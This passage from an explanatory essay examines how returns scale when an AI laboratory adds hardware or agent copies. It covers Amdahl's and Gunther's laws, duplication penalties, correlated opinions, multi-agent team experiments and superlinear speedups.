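An AI laboratory could use extra nodes in Gustafson's way by testing a hundred designs in a week instead of one. This would give it more results and perhaps a better design. But the tests would still take a week, and a feedback loop also depends on how soon each improvement arrives, because the next round of work builds on it.

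*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) illustrates this with a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes using today's tools. They would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, expects AI research to face the same limit. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but each experiment contains long chains of calculations in which every step needs the result of the one before. Only better technology, such as faster chips, can reduce the time these chains take.

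### When extra workers reduce the output

Under Amdahl's law, adding nodes eventually stops helping but never slows the work down. Software projects can fare worse, according to Brooks's law, which Gunther quotes: "Adding more manpower to a late software project makes it later." The people already working have to stop and explain things to the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. The number of pairs rises from 45 among ten people to 499,500 among 1,000.

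Gunther's *universal scalability law* adds a cost for these pairs to Amdahl's formula:

output = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1)).

Here κ (kappa) measures the work needed to keep the nodes consistent with each other. If κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law. If it is above zero, output peaks when N is about √((1 − σ)/κ) and then falls.

Suppose that 5% of the work is sequential, as before, and that κ is 0.0001. Output peaks with 97 nodes, at about 14 times the output of one node. It falls to 6.6 times with 1,000 nodes, and with 10,000 nodes it is slightly lower than with one.

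Gunther derives the law from a model of machines that break down and queue for a single repairman. If all the machines break down together, the time they spend waiting in line produces Amdahl's law. If each repair also takes longer when more machines are waiting, total output eventually falls as machines are added. Something similar could happen to AI agents that all edit the same program. They have to wait their turn to add changes, and each change may force the others to recheck their work. Gunther's existing examples are online reservations and database updates, where many users try to change the same data.

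The outcome depends heavily on how the nodes are organised. Hamann and Reina explain that the squared term comes from assuming that each node deals with all the others, or with a fixed fraction of them. If each of 1,000 nodes works with only ten others, there are 5,000 pairs, and that number grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. Output then needn't fall, although information takes longer to cross the organisation. Human organisations use small teams and managers for much the same reason.

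Hamann and Reina also object that these laws fit a curve to a system's performance without explaining how its members produce it. A laboratory could therefore measure σ and κ for 100 agents and still mispredict the performance of 10,000, if it had to reorganise them as it added more. Some teams do better than linear because their members can do things together that none could do alone (covered in a later section).

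### Searching for an answer that anyone can check

Copies don't have to coordinate much if they are all looking for the same thing and can recognise it when they find it. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 0.01%, then a thousand attempts have a 9.5% chance of solving the problem. That is 952 times as high, so returns are almost linear up to that point. Ten thousand attempts have a 63% chance, and 100,000 are practically certain to succeed. After that, extra attempts add almost nothing because the problem only needs to be solved once.

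The harder the problem, the more copies a laboratory can use before the returns fall much below linear. If p is one in a million, it can use 100,000. A laboratory with many such problems can also move its copies to the next one as soon as it solves the first.

All of this requires a very reliable test. If a test lets through one wrong answer in 10,000 and only one attempt in 10,000 is right, about half of the answers that pass will be wrong. Someone then has to examine every answer that passes, and that person's time limits the search.

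The attempts must also be independent, and attempts by copies of one model may not be. Suppose the model has no chance of solving half the problems in a set, and a 1 in 5,000 chance per attempt on each of the others. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 10,000. But after 10,000 attempts at each problem, the copies have solved 43% of the set instead of 63%, and they will never solve more than half.

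Some searches are too large for any number of copies. Trammell considers whether a laboratory with enough chips could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each parameter were only a 0 or a 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take equipment so large that light could not cross it in many times the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to use what they learn from one experiment to choose the next, so later experiments have to wait for earlier results.

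### Keeping the best of many attempts

Often a problem has no single right answer, and a laboratory wants the best design or plan it can get. If the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical attempt. The best of 1,000 is 3.24 better, and the best of a million is 4.86 better.

These returns grow even more slowly than logarithmic ones. Going from one attempt to 1,000 improves the best result by 3.24 standard deviations, but going from 1,000 to a million improves it by only half as much. Under logarithmic returns, the two gains would be equal. For very large numbers of attempts, the best result improves roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts.

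As with chess ratings, though, returns that grow slowly on one scale may grow quickly on another. If each standard deviation doubled a design's value, the best of 1,000 would be worth about nine times as much as a typical one. If each multiplied it by ten, the best would be worth about 1,700 times as much. Generating huge numbers of attempts therefore makes sense in fields where a few results are worth far more than all the others.

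The laboratory also has to identify the best attempt. Suppose its judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. The attempt that scores highest out of 1,000 will on average be only 1.62 standard deviations better than a typical one. A perfect judge could do nearly as well with ten attempts, so at this point a better judge would help more than having a hundred times as many copies.

### Asking a thousand copies for their opinion

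Sometimes nobody can check the answer until much later. For example, a laboratory could ask 1,000 copies whether an expensive training run is likely to work and combine their opinions. This helps less if the copies make the same mistakes.

Statisticians met this problem in surveys, since people who live in the same village tend to give similar answers. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two opinions, N opinions provide as much evidence as

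N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply the formula to teams of AI agents and call the result the *effective team size*. It has the same form as Amdahl's law, with ρ in place of the sequential share, so it can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,000 copies are worth 9.9 independent advisers and a million are worth just under ten.

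If the copies are estimating a number, averaging 1,000 independent estimates makes the typical error about 32 times smaller. If the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of 0.1, averaging makes the typical error only about three times smaller.

Voting has a similar limit. Suppose each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If 1,000 copies make independent mistakes, the majority is almost certain to be right, but if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.1, the majority is right only about three-quarters of the time. And if each copy is right only 40% of the time, a vote among independent copies does worse than a single copy, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

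Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how much copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed before any discussion. On their scale, where 1 means complete agreement, the copies scored 0.97 on difficult multiple-choice questions and 0.51 on mathematics problems with open answers. Taken at face value, these figures would limit a team of any size to an effective size of about one on the multiple-choice questions and two on the mathematics problems. But copies also agree when they are all correct, so the figures overstate how often they share a mistake.

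The limit of 1/ρ also assumes that the correlation stays the same as the team grows. If the correlation fell in proportion to 1/N, returns would be linear again. New members would then have to think differently from the existing ones, which is harder to arrange with copies than with people.

### What identical copies lose and gain

Human researchers have had different teachers, read different books and worked on different projects. Copies of a model have the same parameters, so they differ only in their instructions, what they have seen since they started, and the random choices they make while writing. If the model picked up a false belief in training, every copy has it.

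Trammell considers this a severe limitation at present. He writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, Einstein's great opponent on the subject.

Copies have much less to explain to each other than human researchers do. A new copy starts with everything the model knows, and its owner can give it the full record of a project, so it can start work at once. Copies can also share code and experimental results in forms that other copies can use immediately. These advantages should make κ smaller in Gunther's formula, so a team could grow much larger before coordination began to reduce its output. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together when AI takes over from people.

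In the Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) suggest that copies might eventually share their internal states directly rather than through language. They guess that better coordination could be worth a factor of three to ten, but have no measurements to support this.

Identical copies are therefore better suited to building something together, or searching for an answer they can check, than to giving a second opinion. An owner could reduce the correlation by training some copies differently or by adding models from other companies. Trammell thinks that AI teams should eventually become more diverse than human ones, because people can retrain a neural network far more easily than a brain. But copies that have learned different things may need to explain more to each other, so they would probably lose some of their coordination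 advantage.

The table applies the formulas to teams of three sizes. Most rows show output as a multiple of one node's output. For search, the figure is the team's chance of success divided by one node's. The last two rows are in standard deviations and independent opinions, so their numbers aren't comparable with the rest.

| Kind of work | Example in AI research | 10 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 1,000,000 nodes |
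|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | checking log files | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fixed problem, 5% sequential | finishing one project sooner | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| Growing problem, 5% of running time sequential | testing more designs in the same week | 9.6 | 950 | 950,000 |
| 5% sequential, and every node coordinates with every other (κ = 0.0001) | editing one shared program | 6.9 | 6.6 | 0.01 |
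| Search with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt | finding a faster program that passes all its tests | 10 | 952 | 10,000 |
| Keeping the best attempt | choosing among designs | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Combining opinions, correlation 0.1 | predicting whether a training run will work | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |

A real research project includes several of these kinds of work. With 1,000 copies, a laboratory could finish the separable work and the easily checked searches very quickly. Most of the remaining time would go on waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next, where extra copies help least. The overall speed-up could still be large, depending on how much of today's research time goes on those slower parts.

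### How much do extra human researchers help?

Economists usually summarise all these effects in one number. They assume that new ideas appear at a rate proportional to S^λ, where S is the amount of research effort and λ (lambda) is the *duplication penalty*. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles, perhaps because several teams make the same discovery, which economists call "stepping on toes".

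Estimates of λ vary widely. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues) uses 1 as its main assumption and 0.75 as a check, and notes that economists have reached no consensus. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines the published estimates and finds an average of only about 0.2. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, but say they know of no good evidence for the value. They halve it to 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6, for extra AI researchers whose computing power for experiments stays fixed.

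| Exponent | Where it comes from | Speed of progress with twice the researchers | With 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bloom and colleagues, main assumption | 2 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | Bloom and colleagues, check | 1.7 | 178 |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden | 1.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | Davidson and Houlden, fixed computing power | 1.2 | 8 |
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves, average | 1.15 | 4 |

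The choice of exponent makes less than a twofold difference to the speed of research when the workforce doubles. But a thousandfold increase could make research either four times or a thousand times as fast, depending on the exponent. Forecasts of what an AI workforce would do are therefore very sensitive to the exponent, which hardly mattered when research staffs grew by a few per cent a year. Forethought's earlier chart of software progress after full automation omitted this effect.

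The average of 0.2 is weak evidence against the hardware argument. Sequeira and Neves found signs of publication bias, so journals may have published some kinds of result more readily than others. The estimates were also higher in studies that measured research by the labour put into it, which is closer to counting copies, and lower in studies that covered only rich countries.

Bloom and colleagues add that λ may depend on how quickly research expands. Doubling a field's staff within a year would probably cause a lot of duplication and bring in less talented people, whereas a gradual expansion gives the field time to adjust. An AI workforce could grow a thousandfold in a few years, so the lower, short-run value of λ seems more relevant. But copies wouldn't become less talented as their number grew, so that part of the human penalty shouldn't apply to them. Duplication could be worse, though,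 because they think alike.

The penalty might disappear. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Michael Kremer, who considered whether λ might be above 1 because researchers benefit from a larger network. They also cite work by Joseph Zeira showing that rival inventors can duplicate each other's efforts even when λ is exactly 1. A laboratory that controls all its copies could avoid that duplication by giving them different tasks.

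Human teams lose some output because their members put in less effort. The Ringelmann effect, which gave Bertalanič and Fortuna their title, is named after a French engineer who found that each person pulled a rope less hard in a group than alone. This is partly because people relax when others share the work, and there is no obvious reason a program would have to do the same.

Greenblatt guesses that AutomatedCorp, the imaginary company with 2,500 times the labour, would make about 20 times the progress, which implies an exponent of about 0.4. That is within Davidson and Houlden's range, but AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and better. Since λ measures the penalty for working in parallel, it shouldn't apply in full to a researcher who thinks faster.

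Trammell has a more basic objection to any fixed exponent. If λ is 0.6, then 100,000 times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast, and a large enough team could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. He argues that only a limited number of researchers can work usefully at once, and that the limit depends on the available tools. For example, an accurate simulator of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology*, and his examples include Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents.

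He thinks past research was usually limited by a shortage of researchers rather than of ways to use them. If so, we have little historical evidence about where the maximum lies, because human research rarely came close to it. An AI workforce might reach it quickly.

Trammell says that researchers have barely studied this limit, and proposes an experiment to measure it. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period matters because progress in a longer study could also slow as the remaining improvements became harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools could show how far those tools raise the number of agents that can usefully work together.

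## What happened when researchers added more AI agents to a team?

Several groups have now run experiments much like the one Trammell proposed. The largest is *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which had teams of 1 to 1,024 AI agents write programs from scratch that behave like existing ones. It used the five hardest of the 200 tasks in the ProgramBench benchmark. The original programs for those five tasks range from about 100,000 to 2.8 million lines. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the original code. Every team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and had six hours.

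A single agent's programs passed 19.3% of the tests on average. That average rose to 20.7% with 8 agents, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128, so using 128 times as many agents increased the pass rate by about half. Zhan and colleagues tried 1,024 agents on only one program, pandoc, which converts documents between formats. One agent passed 33.9% of its tests, 128 agents passed 50.9% and 1,024 agents passed 55.1%.

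On pandoc, each doubling of the team raised the share of tests passed by an average of 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. These returns were slightly worse than logarithmic, which would have added the same amount with each doubling. But this share is a poor measure of work done, because the tests that a half-finished program still fails are probably the harder ones.

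The time a team needs to reach a given score is more useful for the hardware argument. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests after half an hour, 32 agents after an hour and 8 agents after an hour and a half. A single agent still hadn't reached 30% after two hours. Going from 8 agents to 128 made the work about three times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.4. Greenblatt's guess about AutomatedCorp implies the same exponent. But the pandoc estimate comes from a single program, and the scores were checked only every half hour, so the real speed-up could be anything above twofold.

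These teams have no manager. Each agent reads what the others have done, announces the task it will take, does it, tests the result and merges it into the shared code. If its change conflicts with another agent's, it has to rework its own. Gunther's formula describes this kind of overhead, and in the earlier example with κ = 0.0001, output peaked at 97 nodes. The pandoc team was still improving at 1,024 agents, so its coordination overhead must have grown more slowly than in that example. One reason may be that some agents specialized in merging other agents' code, so fewer agents had to coordinate with all the others.

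### Ten teams of ten or one team of 100

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that a single large team can also get worse as it grows. The 12 tasks included writing faster programs for AI chips and finding ways to break into a web browser, and software scored every attempt. Each agent ran for 12 hours on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

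When 100 agents worked separately and the researchers kept the best result, the first 20 agents gave 60% to 94% of the total improvement, depending on the task. When the agents formed one team and shared notes on a forum, larger teams did better up to a point. But on all four tasks where the researchers tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 also scored lower than the best of 100 agents working separately.

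The best of ten separate teams of ten agents beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. It also scored 27% higher than the best of 100 separate agents, averaged over all 12 tasks. Its lead over the best separate agent was largest on a task that involved translating a difficult mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, where the team scored 55 out of 100 and the agent scored 19.

Keeping only the best attempt explains most of this. On one machine-learning task, a typical agent scored 52 with a standard deviation of 12. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 agents should score about 82. A typical team of ten scored 79 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Drawing ten samples instead of 100 lowers the expected best score by about one standard deviation, but working together raised the average by more than two. A single team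 of 100 produces only one result, so there is no best attempt to select. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that large groups, of people or of language models, tend to settle on one solution and stop exploring.

Zhan's teams kept improving well past 64 agents, probably because their work was easier to divide. A large program has thousands of parts that different agents can write, but a team trying to speed up one short program soon runs out of separate things to do. Zhan's agents also ran on a stronger model, which may be better at coordinating.

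Wang and colleagues also compared adding agents with adding time. On the machine-learning task, an agent's average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents sharing notes for six hours scored 5.4 points higher than a single agent. Doubling an agent's speed would be much like doubling its time, so here a second agent helped more than a faster one would have. A faster agent would presumably help more on work where each step depends on the last.

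### Which kinds of work gained from a team?

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to work in organisations. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same model, who communicate through a message board. The table shows some of the model's scores when the chief executive worked alone and when it could hire two, four or eight others.

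| Type of work | Alone | 2 hires | 4 hires | 8 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% |
| Proofs at mathematical olympiad level | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Hard software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |

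Results on work that splits easily kept improving with every increase in the number of agents. Results in mathematics improved a great deal with the first two added agents but slipped back with eight. Results on both kinds of programming were worse with eight added agents than with none.

Much of the improvement came from the extra computation rather than from teamwork. When the researchers kept a single agent working until it had written as much as the eight-hire organisation, it achieved about four-fifths of the organisation's gain on the benchmarks where the organisation had helped. The organisation's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time. The longest chain of steps that had to be done in order contained between 26% and 50% of what its agents wrote, so nine agents finished two to four times faster than one agent writing the same amount.

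Training also seems to matter. With eight hires, Zarov's model gained an average of 3.6 percentage points across 16 benchmarks. Two other models in the same organisation lost 2.7 and 5.2 points, though perhaps only because they were unfamiliar with the organisation's tools. If models can learn to work together, measurements on untrained teams will underestimate what later teams can do.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest range of results. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On financial questions, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. One member could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on the business. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, agents who worked separately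 scored 70% lower than a single agent, and even the best kind of team scored 39% lower.

The Minecraft records show what went wrong. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

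Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. Kim and colleagues gave the team and the single agent the same total amount of computation, so each member of a team had less than the single agent did. The result therefore measures the effect of dividing a fixed amount of computation, whereas the hardware argument is about adding hardware. No team had more than four agents, and within that range the number of agents had no clear effect.

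Few of these tasks resemble AI research, but nanochat-autoresearch does. In it, agents look for better ways to train a small language model. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents working in parallel did no better than one on this task, though they did better on the other three tasks in the experiment. On a programming-contest problem, for example, they raised the average best score by 21%. A result from one task with four agents can't settle how AI research scales, but the task is almost exactly the one Trammell suggested for a test.

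### Teams that stopped improving or got worse

Some of the least encouraging results come from tests in which the agents do almost nothing except coordinate. In *AgentsNet* (2025), each agent can exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. In one task the group must agree on a leader, and in another each agent must pick a different colour from its neighbours. Networks running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved fewer of these problems as they grew from 20 agents to 100, and at 100 they solved almost none.

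If one agent's mistake spoils the result, the arithmetic is the same as for the 100-step proof, so a slightly more reliable model could coordinate a much larger group.

Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, found that the quality of the work levelled off rather than collapsed as they added agents. Their agents passed a piece of work along a network, and at every link another agent criticised it before it moved on. The largest networks had 64 agents doing the work. Linking every pair of them required 2,016 critics, which brought the total to more than 1,000 agents. Quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, and most kinds of network stopped improving at around 100 agents. Simple majority voting levelled off at about eight. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than any leading model of 2026.

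In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that performance peaks and then declines as agents are added. Between one and eight agents took turns speaking over three rounds, and the first speaker wrote the final answer. With small models, adding agents only made the answers worse. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy in abstract algebra rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight.

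Adding agents also made the conversation longer, and models often do worse with long texts. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filler text so that every team's agents had the same amount to read, and the peak remained. The algebra figures come from this version. The researchers concluded that the decline came from coordination.

But the researchers asked only 17 questions in each subject and ran each test three times. The fall from 73% to 65% amounts to four answers out of 51, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. Their agents also had to speak one after another, so every extra agent made the team slower, and a laboratory with spare hardware would be unlikely to run them that way.

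### How many independent opinions do 30 agents have?

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of 1 to 30 agents in 44 combinations of model, task and method. They used the formula for correlated opinions to work out each team's effective size, and asked how the correlation between agents changed as the team grew. In their model,

correlation = c / N^b,

where N is the number of agents, c is a constant and b is the *correlation exponent*. If b is 0, the effective team size has a fixed ceiling of 1/c, and if b is 1 or more, returns are linear. In between, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team.

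In one set of tests the agents debated, meaning each saw the others' answers and could change its own. The correlation exponent was close to 0. The effective team size levelled off at about 1.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematics problems with open answers, so thirty agents supplied less variety than two independent ones would have.

The agents gave more varied answers to the mathematics problems when they couldn't see each other's work and only reconsidered their own. The correlation exponent rose to about 0.25, and 30 agents had an effective size of about six. If that trend continued far beyond the teams in the experiment, 1,000 agents would have an effective size of about 17, and a million about 96. But these figures are based on how many different answers the agents gave. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured whether agents were right or wrong on the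 same problems, every method reached a fixed ceiling.

Discussion itself contributed very little to accuracy. Agents working alone answered about 10% of the mathematics problems correctly. Debate raised this by 16 percentage points, but it rose by 18 when agents just reconsidered their own answers. The ceiling remained when researchers changed how many other agents each one heard from or how many rounds they debated.

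Mixing models from three families raised the ceiling from 1.8 to 2.9 on the mathematics problems and from 1.2 to between 1.8 and 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions. A large mixed team was still worth fewer than three independent members.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found a larger benefit from variety. They tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions. Sixteen identical agents that voted got 65.3% right. Two agents with different models and different instructions got 67.7%, and the best mixed teams reached 76.9%. Teams of identical agents gained little beyond about four members, and mixed teams little beyond about eight. However, the 65.3% figure is an average over three models, including the weakest, so some of the mixed teams' advantage may come from having a better model.

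Both studies relied mainly on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried a version with 32 billion, and its ceiling was lower still. Better models agree more often partly because they are more often right, so more agreement doesn't necessarily make them less useful in a team. The questions also had known answers that took minutes at most to work out, so there was little work to divide. These results apply to AI research mainly when a laboratory asks many copies of a model for a judgement it can't check.

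### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The big AI projects of 2026 look very different from these experiments. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that the agents took 88 hours. According to Zarov and colleagues, the 10,000 figure includes only the agents in the group that produced the final proof.

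That comes to 880,000 hours of work by agents. If returns were linear, one agent would have needed about 100 years to do the same work. If speed instead grew with the number of agents to the power 0.4, as it did on pandoc, one agent would have needed about five months. The result is compatible with either, because the run used only one group size and so can't show how speed changes with the number of agents.

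Mathematics suits large groups unusually well. A long proof consists of many intermediate statements, and different agents can try to prove different ones. Once a computer has checked the proof of one statement, the other agents can rely on that statement without reading its proof. Wrong attempts waste computing time but do no other damage.

Choosing the overall strategy is harder to divide among agents, and who deserves credit for it here is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents mostly carried out a strategy that people had already found. If OpenAI is right, the agents may have found the strategy too, which would be much stronger evidence that adding agents can help with the part of research that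 is hardest to divide.

Engineers have also used agents to rewrite very large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude as it moved about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes a similar project at GitHub that produced more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000.

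Rewriting a program has the same two advantages as a proof. Agents can translate different parts separately, and they can run the new version against the old one to check that it behaves the same way. Nobody has to decide what the program should do, because the old one already does it. The agents also have the original code to copy from, which Zhan's agents did not.

These projects compare AI with people, so they can't show how much each extra agent added. In the experiments that measured this, the gains usually shrank as teams grew. For example, on the olympiad-level proofs that Zarov and colleagues tested, the first two extra agents added about 20 percentage points and the next two added only 1.5.

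### Did more AI work become more finished software?

A team of agents can produce a lot of work that never reaches users. Two studies of programmers who use AI compare how much code they write with how much software they release.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. They did double it, as measured by pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, so the extra work doesn't seem to have been careless. But the developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, which would raise the number of pull requests without adding anything to the product.

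Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't keep up with coding activity either.

Amdahl's law is one possible explanation for the gap. If coding made up about 36% of the work behind each release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast without changing anything else, releases would rise by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and prepare it for users. The true share is uncertain, since a 180% increase is the top of the measured range and some of the new code may lead to releases later.

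In both studies people still did much of the remaining work. A laboratory that also automated its reviewing and planning could avoid those delays, at least where tests can show whether the code works. It would still have to wait for its experiments to run, and a thousand more agents proposing changes would lengthen the queue for its chips.

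## What limits does physics set, and can returns be more than proportional?

The agent teams in those experiments mostly gained less than proportionally from extra agents. Computer scientists have an argument that a group of machines can never gain more than proportionally. Suppose 1,000 nodes finish a job in an hour. A single node could imitate them by doing a little of the first node's work, then a little of the second's, and so on through all 1,000 before returning to the first. It would finish in 1,000 hours, so the 1,000 nodes are at most 1,000 times as fast as one.

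*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives a general argument that N nodes can be at most N times as fast as one. A single node can imitate N nodes by doing their work in turn, which takes N times as long. If the N nodes ran K times as fast as the best program for one node, the imitation would run K/N times as fast as that program. K can't be larger than N, because the imitation would then be faster than the best program.

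One copy of an AI could imitate a team in much the same way, by saving its notes as one team member and loading the notes of the next. On Wang and colleagues' machine-learning task, two agents sharing notes for six hours did better than one agent working for twelve. This apparent superlinear return came from a better way of working, since one agent alternating between the two roles should have matched the pair in twelve hours. *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (2011) likewise attributes apparent superlinear speedups to a badly chosen baseline.

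The argument assumes that the single node can store everything the N nodes store, can reach all of it just as quickly, and is allowed N times as long to run. When engineers measure superlinear speedups, usually one of these assumptions has failed or the single node was running a poor program.

### Why some measured speedups are superlinear

A processor keeps the data it is using in a small, fast memory called a *cache*, and the rest in larger, slower memory. If 100 nodes divide a problem between them, each node's share may fit in its cache even though the whole problem wouldn't fit in one. Each node then works faster than a single node would on the whole problem.

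*On the Strong Scaling of the Spectral Element Solver Nek5000* (2017) reports this effect in fluid simulations on the Mira supercomputer. As each processor's share of the problem shrank, the processors fetched data from outside the cache less often. *Understanding Superlinear Speedup in Current HPC Architectures* (2024) describes superlinear speedups of over 300% for another fluid simulator on recent AMD processors, whereas users of the previous generation had expected 10% to 20%.

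These gains don't continue as the machine grows. Ristov, Prodan and colleagues explain in *Superlinear Speedup in HPC Systems* that the gains occur only for certain problem sizes and numbers of processors. Beyond that range, the processors lose more time communicating than they save by using the cache.

A shortage of almost any part can produce the same illusion. In *Hadoop Superlinear Scalability*, Gunther, Puglia and Tomasette sorted 100 gigabytes of data on groups of rented computers. Returns were superlinear when each computer had one disk, but linear or worse when each had four. The small groups with one disk per computer were probably short of disk capacity, which made the larger groups look better by comparison. Even with one disk each, returns fell below linear at about 99 computers.

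In the extreme case, the problem doesn't fit in one machine's memory. Suppose a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, a chip's memory holds 250, and the chip reads its own memory 100 times as fast as it reads from storage. If the hardware has to read the whole model to produce each token, a lone chip must fetch 750 gigabytes from storage every time. Four chips can together hold the whole model in fast memory, which makes them about 300 times as fast as one. This jump happens only once, because a node already has enough memory to run one copy. Here a node would consist of four chips, and adding a second node would only double the output.

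Luck can also make the speedup from a parallel search look superlinear. Suppose the right item is number 501 in a list of 1,000. A searcher who starts at the top checks 501 items. If a second searcher starts halfway down and finds the item at once, two searchers are 501 times as fast as one. If the right item were number 500, the second searcher wouldn't help. Averaged over every position, two searchers take about half as long as one. Similarly, ten AI agents trying ten approaches may finish far sooner than one agent that spends weeks on a hopeless approach. But a single agent could avoid most of that loss by giving each approach an hour in turn.

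In *More Bang for the Buck*, Köppeler, Pacut and colleagues deliberately produced superlinear returns by modifying a firewall, a program that compares internet traffic with a list of rules. Each processor core always received the same kinds of traffic and moved the rules it used most to the top of its list. In the ideal case, ten cores each search a list that is effectively a tenth as long, and all ten work at once, so together they are 100 times as fast as one core. With 32 cores, the firewall ran 220 times as fast as the ordinary single-core version on real sets of rules and up to 800 times as fast on artificial ones.

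But about half of this effect doesn't need extra cores. In a simulation, Köppeler and colleagues ran many specialised workers on a single core, and the speed still rose in proportion to the number of workers. Compared with one core organised this way, extra cores would bring roughly linear returns. The superlinear growth must also end by the time each worker has only one item left on its list.

AI copies might gain from specialising too. A copy that works on only one part of a large program can keep the relevant code in memory, while a copy that moves between parts has to reread the code each time it switches. Specialising further would save nothing more once each copy had a narrow enough job.

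Akl (2018), in *Unconventional Wisdom*, disagrees that superlinear speedup is impossible, and describes computations that achieve it even against the best program for one processor. Parallel machines can also meet deadlines that a single machine can't. If 1,000 sensors each show a new reading every second, and a node needs a second to process one reading, a single node misses 999 readings every second and can't recover them by working longer. Similarly, two robots may be able to lift a beam that neither could move alone. An AI company racing a competitor also faces a deadline, so 1,000 nodes could be worth more than 1,000 times as much to it as one, even though they would do only 1,000 times as much computing.

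### How the speed of light changes the argument

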